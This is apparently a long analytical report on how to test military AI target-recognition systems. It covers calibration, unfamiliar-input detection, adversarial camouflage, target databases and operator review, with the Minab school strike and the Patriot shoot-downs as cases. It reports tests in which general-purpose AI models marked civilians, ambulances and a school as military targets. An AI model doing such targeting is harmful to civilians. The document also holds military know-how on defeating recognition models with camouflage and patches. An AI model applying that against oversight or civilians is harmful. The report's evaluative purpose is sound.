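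The stability score can hide a drop in performance. Wayformer scored 1.03 for stability on the safety-critical shift, which indicates no loss, although its final-position error was 11% higher on the held-out scenes. Removing the dangerous scenes from the training data had left an easier set of familiar scenes, and Wayformer's better results there cancelled out the loss. Testers who use such ratios should also report the raw error for each condition.

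The choice of which error to measure also matters. In the safety-critical scenes, the share of AutoBot's predictions that came within 25 cm of another road user's real path rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer's share rose by only 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%, but was still about twice AutoBot's. The three largest models predicted positions much better than the naive model but did worse on these near-collisions. Similarly, a weapon's model that names vehicles more accurately may still flag more civilian ones.

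The study covers only driving, and its data don't record weather or time of day. The team trained each model only once per split, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But military testers can use the same method without collecting new data, for instance by holding out the foggiest 15% of their images or everything from one test range. They need the developer's help, because the method requires retraining the model. A buyer who has only the finished model must rely on degraded images or new recordings.

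### Field recordings and the Maven figures

Testers should repeat the measurement on recordings from the field and compare the two results. Suppose the model scores 70% in simulated fog with visibility of 500 m but 50% in real fog of the same density. Something is missing from the simulation, perhaps water on the lens or crews who drive differently when they can't see, and testers should trust the rest of the simulated curve less. A simulation can also underestimate performance, as it did for Qian and colleagues, whose model for underwater signals did better in the sea than under simulated changes.

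Few such figures are public, and the best-known ones concern the Pentagon's Project Maven. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that Maven's early detections in drone video over Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Bloomberg published later Pentagon data in 2024. According to Military Times' summary of those data, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

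The 60% is an average across conditions, but the share of images from each condition is unknown. If accuracy in adverse conditions was 30% and a quarter of the images showed such conditions, accuracy on the rest was 70%. If half of the images did, accuracy on the rest was 90%. Those would be very different systems, and a reader can't tell which one the Army tested. Military Times also gives no score for the analysts in bad weather. They presumably scored below their overall 84% in those conditions too, so comparing that figure with Maven's 30% would be misleading.

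The figures are also old. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that they come from evaluations in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and in 2026 it still called them the most recent public test data. It also reports that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors and has no independent way to measure whether the gap between Maven and the analysts has narrowed. Recognition software has improved since 2024, so 60% is probably a poor guide to Maven today. But a general improvement doesn't show that the loss in bad weather has shrunk, so a commander who depends on the system should ask for new figures for each condition.

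Evidence from Ukraine suggests that camouflage can be as damaging as weather. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". This is one manufacturer's estimate, with no published test behind it, and he doesn't say how he counted missed targets. It deserves some weight because a company has little reason to understate its product's performance. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works in large offensives, where the targets are not camouflaged. If he is right, a single accuracy figure for the war in Ukraine would mean little, because accuracy depends on whether the enemy is dug in or on the move.

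### A graded test in simulation

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) contains a graded test of a different kind. The company asked several AI models to write software that would steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, and it made the vehicle harder to follow from one setting to the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5, achieved these results:

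| Simulated vehicle | Launches that hit |
|---|---|
| Parked, in conspicuous colours | 80% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% |
| Moving at varying speed among roadside clutter | 30% |
| In low-contrast colours | 8% |
| Camouflaged, evading or among decoys | No consistent success |

These scores come from code that a model was still developing, not from a fielded recognition system. Every launch counted, including the early ones that the model used to find its mistakes, so finished software might do better. The simulated pictures were much simpler than real ones, which made parts of the task easier, but Anthropic notes that a vehicle is also easier to camouflage in a simulation. Fielded drones may carry better cameras or separate equipment for tracking a target.

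So the 8% can't be used to predict how a real drone would perform, but the order of the settings is more informative. Software that hit a bright, parked vehicle four times out of five almost never hit one that blended into its surroundings. A developer who demonstrated the software only on the parked vehicle would have reported an 80% hit rate. The drop agrees with Matviyuk's account, although a simulation and one interview are thin evidence.

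### Errors on clear images

A target can be hard to recognise even when visibility is good. A school next to a barracks, for example, may look like part of the base. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on such scenes. Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government.

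For one set of tests, researchers built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, ambulances and medics. They took pictures of it from almost 200 viewpoints and asked the models to mark military targets. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In one scene, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians.

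Another test used real satellite images of the Minab school that the US missile hit and the military compound beside it. The images were from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall between the two, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The researchers counted an error when a model drew a box covering the school building or marked a point inside the building's outline. Each model had 32 plain trials. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them (69%) and OpenAI's models never did, according to *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by NDTV.

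With only 32 trials, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be between about 53% and 85%, and a true rate of up to about 9% could still produce no errors. A larger problem is that all the trials concerned one place, so they show how consistently a model makes this mistake but not how often it would confuse other schools with military buildings. Measuring that would require images of many schools, including some far from any base.

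The study also measured the models' willingness to pick targets, and Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. The difference matters because a model that marks nothing makes no false identifications. According to another NDTV article, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, marked a target in only 6% of its responses to satellite images, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have rarely marked the school even if it couldn't tell a school from a barracks. To compare how well models recognise targets, testers would need to report the real military objects each model found as well as the civilian ones it marked.

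Anthropic told reporters that the results were not acceptable and that the uses in the study broke its rules. It also said the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. It added that today's leading AI systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits such uses of its public models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they were preparing further safeguards. Google said its models aren't designed for these purposes.

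Those replies are fair, since Vals AI tested commercial models without the legal checks and human review of a military targeting process, and its trials don't show that any of these models contributed to the strike on the school. The trials are still useful for deciding which images to include in tests of target recognition. Adding fog to pictures of tanks would not have exposed this error. A graded test should also include civilian objects that resemble military ones or stand beside them, starting with clear images, because a model that fails on those is unlikely to do better in bad weather.

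### When the enemy chooses the conditions

An average weighted by the local climate is a reasonable forecast of a recognition model's accuracy in varied weather, because weather doesn't change in order to defeat the model. Suppose instead that testers try six kinds of enemy camouflage, and the model scores 90%, 90%, 88%, 85%, 80% and 30%, for an average of 77%. Once the enemy learns which kind works best, its crews will use that one on every vehicle they can, and accuracy in the field will approach 30%, the lowest score, which is the one given by a worst-case test.

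Testers need to limit the worst case they consider, because an enemy could always hide a tank in a tunnel, where every model scores zero. They should write down what the enemy has available, including materials, time and knowledge of the system. Gupta and Passerone sort attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model itself, a gray-box attacker trains a substitute because images that fool one model often fool another, and a black-box attacker can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs. Some drones carry the recognition model on board, and drones crash and get captured, so testers should assume that the enemy will eventually have a copy of any such model.

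Within these limits, a team playing the enemy looks for whatever lowers accuracy most. A graded test can't replace this search. Gupta and Passerone report that printed patches and stickers are among the most common physical attacks on vision models. Random noise would almost never produce such a pattern, so a model could pass every step of a noise test and still fail because of a sticker. An enemy with more time may also find something worse than the team did.

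If a test covers six kinds of camouflage with only 50 images each, the lowest of the six scores is probably a little too low by chance. Testers should retest that kind of camouflage on new images before they report its score.

The enemy can also choose when to move. An army that knows the other side's drones fail in fog will wait for fog before moving its launchers. In the example at the start of this section, the model's expected accuracy is 87% in a climate with bad weather one day in twenty, but it falls to 30% if the launchers move only on those days.

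## Testing whether the system knows when it is likely to be wrong

A recognition model usually attaches a confidence to each answer, such as "launcher, 93%", and other software compares that number with a threshold. If the confidence is above the threshold, the software alerts an analyst or, in an autonomous weapon, starts an attack. Otherwise, it does nothing or refers the image to a person. The most harmful errors are usually those made with confidence above the threshold, and overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those there are.

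Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 images right, and the system acts only on answers with more than 90% confidence. The first model gives 600 such answers, of which 12 are wrong. The second gives 900, of which 150 are wrong. Both models are 80% accurate, but the second would make the system act on a wrong answer more than twelve times as often.

### Calibration

A neural network computes a raw score z for each class of object that it has learned. A formula called softmax then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

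pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Developers usually take the largest share as the model's confidence, but the formula does not ensure that answers given 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. The shares must also add up to 100% across the known classes, so a model that has learned only tanks, lorries and launchers will divide 100% among those three when given a picture of a tractor. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that a model's uncertainty can be extremely high for inputs far from its training examples, yet it still gives an answer, "not knowing that it doesn't know".

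Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, testers build a reliability table. They sort the model's answers into bands by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. Here is an invented table for 1,000 images:

| Stated confidence | Images | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Gap |
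|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 100 | 50% | 48% | 2 points |
| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Over 90% | 500 | 96% | 80% | 16 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in band b and N is the total number of images. For this table, the ECE is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 11.2 points. But if the system acts only on answers with confidence above 90%, the relevant gap is 16 points, and 100 of those 500 answers are wrong.

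The ECE can even be zero for a badly calibrated model. For example, a model might assign 90% confidence to its answer for every image but be right on 98% of clear images and 58% of foggy ones. If a fifth of the test images are foggy, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, which matches its confidence, but in fog its confidence is 32 points too high. Testers therefore need a reliability table for each condition, just as they need accuracy by condition. This model's confidence is also useless for deciding which answers to trust, because it never varies. A useful confidence score has to be well calibrated and higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

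### The Air Force's missile finder

The best-known military example of bad calibration comes from a US Air Force experiment. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described it in 2021, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target recognition program had done well in perfect conditions. At first, it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though its confidence was 90%.

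The system's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 65 percentage points. If most answers had a confidence near 90%, an 80% confidence threshold would have stopped very few errors. Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

Much about the test is not public, including the number of images, the kinds of sensor and model, and how the team measured confidence. The 25% might be the share of missiles that the program found or the share of its reports that were right. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, although Defense One describes this as a subtle tweak. The public account doesn't show which change lowered accuracy. The 65-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how overconfident other systems are, but the test is still good evidence that confidence can stay high when accuracy falls sharply.

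Simpson said this was not the algorithm's fault, because "we fed it the wrong training data". More varied images would probably have raised the accuracy, but training data will always lack some angle or sensor. A reliability table for the overhead images would have exposed the false confidence, whatever its cause.

### Rare targets and false alerts

When real targets are rare, false alerts can outnumber true ones, as in the earlier example of launchers among lorries, and noise makes this worse. Suppose a system scans 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. It detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. That gives 18 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so just under half of the alerts are right. If noise cuts the detection rate to 60% and raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, the system gives 12 true alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one alert in nine is right.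 It also misses eight targets instead of two.

Noise made the alerts less reliable mainly by raising the false-alarm rate. If noise had cut detection to 60% but left the false-alarm rate at 2%, 38% of the alerts would have been right. With detection at 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 16% would have been right.

For a detection rate d, a false-alarm rate f and a share of targets s, the probability that an alert is right is:

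P(target | alert) = d × s / (d × s + f × (1 − s))

On a test set in which half of the objects are targets, the odds that an alert is right in good conditions would be 90 to 2, or 45 to 1. A developer who calibrated the system on that set would attach a confidence of 98% to each alert. To correct this for the field, testers multiply the odds by the ratio of targets to other objects there. With 20 targets for every 980 other objects, the odds become 45 × 20/980, or 0.92 to 1, which is a confidence of 48%. Testers can't correct for noise in this way, because noise changes the detection and false-alarm rates. In this example, noise lowers the odds on the balanced test set to 6 to 1, and testers would learn that only by measuring its effect.

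Looking at the same thing many times produces still more errors. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is 95% accurate on each image but needs up to 30 images to cover one item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error across 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A drone that films the same field for an hour will tend to repeat the same mistake, so its chance of at least one error will rise more slowly. Testers should still count false alerts per hour or per mission, since an error rate per image can sound small.

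### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Better calibration helps only with the kinds of input that testers have sampled. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to handle the rest by flagging inputs unlike the training data. Most detectors compute a score for how unfamiliar an input is and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Researchers often grade them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

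The simplest detectors use the model's outputs and flag any answer with low confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this confuses doubt about which familiar type an object is with doubt about whether it is familiar at all. A half-hidden tank may get low confidence because it could be either of two familiar types, while an unfamiliar tractor may get high confidence because it shares a few features with a launcher. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, output-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

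Other detectors use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image just before it chooses a class, and measure how far these are from the features of the training images. This fails if the network never learned features that distinguish the new object from those it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and lorries and then gave it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal features for the two were similar, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A recognition model that has learned to tell tanks from lorries may similarly have no features that separate a tank from a good decoy.

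Developers can also train several models and flag the inputs on which they disagree. But models trained on the same images have the same gaps, so they may all give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues add that models agree more as their training data grow, even about objects that are absent from the data. Running several models also takes more computing power, which is scarce on a small drone. Hodge and colleagues consider such methods useful for checking a model before use, but insufficient for most safety-critical systems in operation.

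Monitors on the sensor avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the recognition model. They can check for blur, frozen frames, delayed data or readings in the wrong units. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that assumes a temperature is in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. But these monitors can't replace the other methods, because a sensor that is working properly will still take a sharp picture of a decoy.

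Adding an "unknown" class works only if the training examples for that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a model to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It put bottles and cans in the unknown class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The most relevant evidence comes from radar images. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, US Navy and Air Force researchers trained networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles with heavy artificial noise. They used a detector that measures the distance from each new image to the nearest reference image, and set the threshold to flag 1% of the reference images. The table gives the range across four of their networks.

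| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy on all the images |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle of about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the networks classified the clean ones better. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. The researchers conclude that the flags are not a good proxy for how well a model will perform. The flags still contained some information, since among the real images from similar angles, each network was 10 to 24 points more accurate on those the detector accepted than on those it flagged.

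The team trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting numbers. At the steeper angle, their accuracy ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. That test had only 114 images and two types of vehicle, but the range is wide enough that testers should test the exact network the armed forces will use, not another trained the same way. The best and worst networks must have disagreed on most of the images, so comparing several networks would probably have given a warning here.

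### Why one threshold doesn't suit every condition

The radar experiment illustrates the objection that no single threshold suits all conditions. A threshold that flagged 1% of the noisy reference images flagged roughly half to nine-tenths of the clean ones. Similarly, a threshold set in clear weather could flag nearly everything in haze, or one set in haze could flag too little on a clear day.

Changing the threshold doesn't help if the detector's scores are in the wrong order. *SABRE* (2026) compares detectors on ordinary photographs and on images of tissue. Several that did well on photographs fell below chance on tissue, where they rated familiar images as stranger than real outliers. Detectors based on the density of the training data held up on tissue, but the best detector differed by domain. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for military sensors, so testers shouldn't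 assume that a detector chosen for one sensor will work on another.

Small changes are hard to catch at any threshold. According to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), most detectors added to a finished model had an AUROC of only 54% to 59% on photographs close to the training set, and did better only when the change was larger. The Navy and Air Force team's radar detector also did well on large changes, flagging every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, so a demonstration on inputs like these is very little evidence that a detector will catch small ones.

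One possible remedy is to combine several signals. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines the strength of the model's outputs, how easily a small change to the input would alter the answer, and whether the answer stays the same when the image is transformed. Across four large image models, this combination had the best average AUROC of 15 methods against images altered to fool the classifier. However, the alterations were not designed to fool the detector as well, which a capable enemy would try to do. Li and colleagues are less hopeful about combinations because the ones they tested didn't consistently beat a single good score.

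Another remedy is to let the rule change with conditions. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) adjusts the detector to the recent stream of inputs and reports large gains over fixed detectors when the weather-like conditions and the objects both change. But in a weapon, the rule in use would no longer be the one testers approved, and an enemy who controls part of the stream might be able to shift it. Switching among a fixed set of thresholds according to measured visibility or jamming is cruder but much easier to test.

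Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Some want models to cope with every change in image quality and detectors to flag only new kinds of object. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues in response that some damage makes an image impossible to classify, but acknowledges that there is no universal boundary between images to classify and images to flag. For a military system, the user's minimum accuracy can set that boundary. The system should flag dense fog if it pushes the model's accuracy below the minimum, but flagging light rain only wastes time if accuracy stays above it.

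### Acting, abstaining or asking a person

With a calibrated confidence, a system can act on an answer, abstain by giving none, or pass the image to a person. The threshold for acting depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that the object is a target, W the cost of a wrong attack and M the cost of missing a real target. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and abstaining has an expected cost of p × M, so acting is the better choice only when:

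p > W / (W + M)

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 90%. Any threshold implies such a ratio, though commanders may dislike putting numbers on lives. The law of war also forbids some attacks whatever the ratio. The rule is safe only if p is close to the true probability. The Air Force program's stated 90% would be at this threshold. At its real 25%, acting would make sense only if missing a target were more than three times as bad as attacking the wrong thing.

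Abstaining improves accuracy only to the extent that the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the invented reliability table above, the model is right on 73% of images. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, it gives up half of its answers and is right on only 80% of the rest.

The radar study shows that abstention can discard many more right answers than wrong ones. One of its networks correctly classified 93% of the 1,345 clean simulated images, but the detector flagged 1,218 of the 1,345. A system that abstained on every flagged image would have lost 1,135 right answers to avoid 83 wrong ones. On the real images from similar angles, another network would have lost 212 right answers and avoided 194 wrong ones, which might be acceptable if a wrong answer could start an attack.

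A system that abstains whenever conditions are bad can also have a very low error rate and still be useless. It gives no answers in fog or under jamming, when the unit may need it most, and an enemy can make it abstain with a smoke grenade. If it controls a ship's gun and a missile is ten seconds away, abstaining may mean losing the ship. Testers should therefore report both accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, for every condition.

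Passing the hard cases to a person adds to that person's workload. The noisy system in the base-rate example raises 110 alerts per 1,000 objects. At two minutes each, checking them takes one analyst nearly four hours, and the analyst may not be able to see through the fog either. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many flags on familiar inputs slow the system down and make operators distrust it. Testers also need to test how operators respond to the alerts. For cases when nobody can answer in time, the designers have to choose a safe fallback, such as tracking the object without firing or waiting for a second sensor.

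### Running the tests

Testers can start by recalibrating the model on labelled samples from the field. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a number T before the softmax step. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and with two classes, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Testers choose the T that best fits one part of the field sample and check it on another part, from different sites or days.

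A single T can't correct a model that is overconfident in fog and underconfident in clear weather, so each condition may need its own. Testers also need about 860 independent answers at 90% confidence to measure, to within 2 percentage points either way, how often such answers are right. Recalibration wouldn't have made the Air Force program more accurate, but it could have lowered the stated confidence to 25%, so users would at least have known to ignore the answers.

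Next, testers should inject unfamiliar inputs. They can withhold a type of vehicle from training and see how the model responds to it, or add civilian machinery, animals, new decoys and pictures from a damaged sensor. Most of these inputs should closely resemble the real targets, because detectors of unfamiliar inputs easily catch those that look very different. The set should also include harmless changes. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which ought to work normally under black ones, so a detector that flags the black ceiling raises a needless alarm. They recommend a measurable requirement, which could be that the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar vehicles while flagging no more than 5% of familiar ones. Testers should check the requirement separately in each condition.

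Testers should count the confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with confidence above the threshold for action, and examine each one. Twenty errors spread over many kinds of object need a different remedy from twenty ambulances labelled as missile launchers. Even if none of 300 independent confident answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a system that gives 2,000 such answers a day would make about 20 confident errors daily.

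## Testing the operators and databases around the model

A target recommendation usually depends on a recognition model and databases of known sites, and it passes through ranking software and analysts before a commander decides whether to strike. Errors can enter at any step, so even a good test of the model covers only part of the risk.

In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the whole "sociotechnical system": the model, its data and interfaces, the operators, the command structure and the tempo of the operation. They start from the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military. People have to make that check using the software's output, so a state can't show that it complies unless it knows how well they do this under pressure. AI companies mostly test their models in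 static settings to compare them with competitors, which can't measure whether an analyst with hundreds of recommendations to check will notice a wrong one.

Testing the whole chain is expensive, and testers may not be able to tell from a bad result which step failed, so they still need to test the model separately. But some failures appear only when the steps run together. A strike in Iran is the best-documented recent example.

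### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

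The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, the wall between the school and the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website.

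US target records still listed the building as a Guard facility. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

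The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery of the site. If that is right, the imagery dates from about 2019, when the wall and the playground were already there, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Someone also needed to look at the imagery and ask whether the building was still part of the base.

The officials told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven before the war with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies, but nobody has explained why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.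 Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that what users believe often comes to differ from the contract terms.

A simple test could have exposed this misunderstanding. Testers could have asked the staff which checks Maven performed, loaded an outdated record, and seen whether anyone or anything flagged it.

The military also has an optional process, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for the school. The officials said no one from the military's civilian-harm teams, which the Pentagon had cut heavily, reviewed the site.

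There is no final death toll. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the total at 168. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that the US had not confirmed any figure and quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the Iranian figures.

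### What remains disputed about Minab

Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame because they had fed Maven stale data. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg also blamed outdated intelligence, but added that some staff had relied too much on Maven. Both accounts can be true, and the software may have worked as intended if people failed to correct the record and then trusted it to catch the mistake.

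It isn't established that AI chose this target. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public evidence shows that the school was one of them. The officials' account also doesn't establish whether Maven's ranking made a difference. The Guard's navy was already high on Central Command's list, so planners without Maven might have picked the same building from the same record.

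A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it. That would be a second error, in addition to the outdated classification. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The US government rejected the mission's report.

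The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but they remain secret. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that officials planned to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. As of early December, no news outlet appears to have reported the findings' release.

On the facts already public, perfect image recognition alone would not have been enough. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the attack was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates, though he has no inside knowledge. A missile sent to a building's coordinates will hit that building whatever it is now used for. A recognition model might have spotted the playground, although some of the models that Vals AI tested marked this school as a target. But the model's output would have helped only if someone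 had compared it with the target record and acted on the difference.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can judge how good the functions are without knowing how many outdated records they missed.

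### Testing the target database

The share of stale records grows with their age. If a fraction r of sites changes use each year, the share of records out of date after t years is:

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

If 1% of correct records became wrong each year, an invented rate, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about 96 errors if built from 10-year-old records and about 182 if built from 20-year-old ones. The real rate is unknown and must vary a lot by type of site, since a barracks in a growing town might become a school but a runway rarely does. Testers can estimate it by drawing records at random, sorting them by age and type of site, and having a separate team check each one against recent imagery and local sources such as maps and school websites.

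Adding reviews doesn't help catch an outdated record if every reviewer relies on that record. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 20 outdated records, and four reviewers each catch 80% of the errors their evidence reveals. If they use separate evidence and their mistakes are independent, each outdated record has a 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, chance of getting past all four, so probably none of the 20 will. If one reviewer looks at new imagery and the other three consult the old database, four of the 20 get through on average. If all four consult the database, all 20 get through. Minab also went through several reviews. Testers should therefore trace where each reviewer's information comes from before counting the reviews as safeguards.

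They should also have an analyst enter a change in a site's use in each tool that analysts have, and record how long each correction takes to appear on the commander's screen. In the Minab case, the correction would not have appeared even after seven years.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In air defence, an operator may have about a minute to catch an error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft.

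On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not get a wider picture from other units. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

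On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command investigated and found that the Patriot system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It reported in 2005 that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow. But the Patriots in Iraq engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

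Two losses in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 0.005%. A trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of producing at least one such loss, so testers can't wait for the error to occur. They have to recreate the conditions for it, in which a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder flies towards a battery that has lost its communications and the crew has one minute to decide whether to fire. If crews fire in ten of twenty such trials, the army learns that they often shoot at friendly aircraft in these conditions, which thousands of normal flights would not have shown.

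### How much time reviewers have

People who review lists of ground targets usually have more time than a Patriot crew, but their time per target shrinks as the list grows. Shoker and Dorsey write that the US credits AI decision-support systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Suppose 20 people review them, each working one 12-hour shift a day. They have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have 2.9 minutes per target.

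Twenty is a plausible number of people to review targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. The number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran campaign isn't public.

These times are also optimistic, since they leave out breaks, meetings and hard cases. If two people have to check each target, the time available for each check halves. If half of the day's 1,000 targets arrive within two hours, reviewers have 4.8 minutes for each, even with all 20 on duty. Planners can instead start from the time a proper check takes and calculate how many reviewers they need. If a check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets a day need 42 reviewers and 5,000 need 209.

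The calculation exaggerates the pressure in one respect, because armed forces can check fixed sites long before a war. The US had years to check the school in Minab. The time limit matters most for new and moving targets, and for fixed ones that planners add or approve at the last minute. But Bloomberg's sources said the demand for an overwhelming first strike shortened the time for finalising targets.

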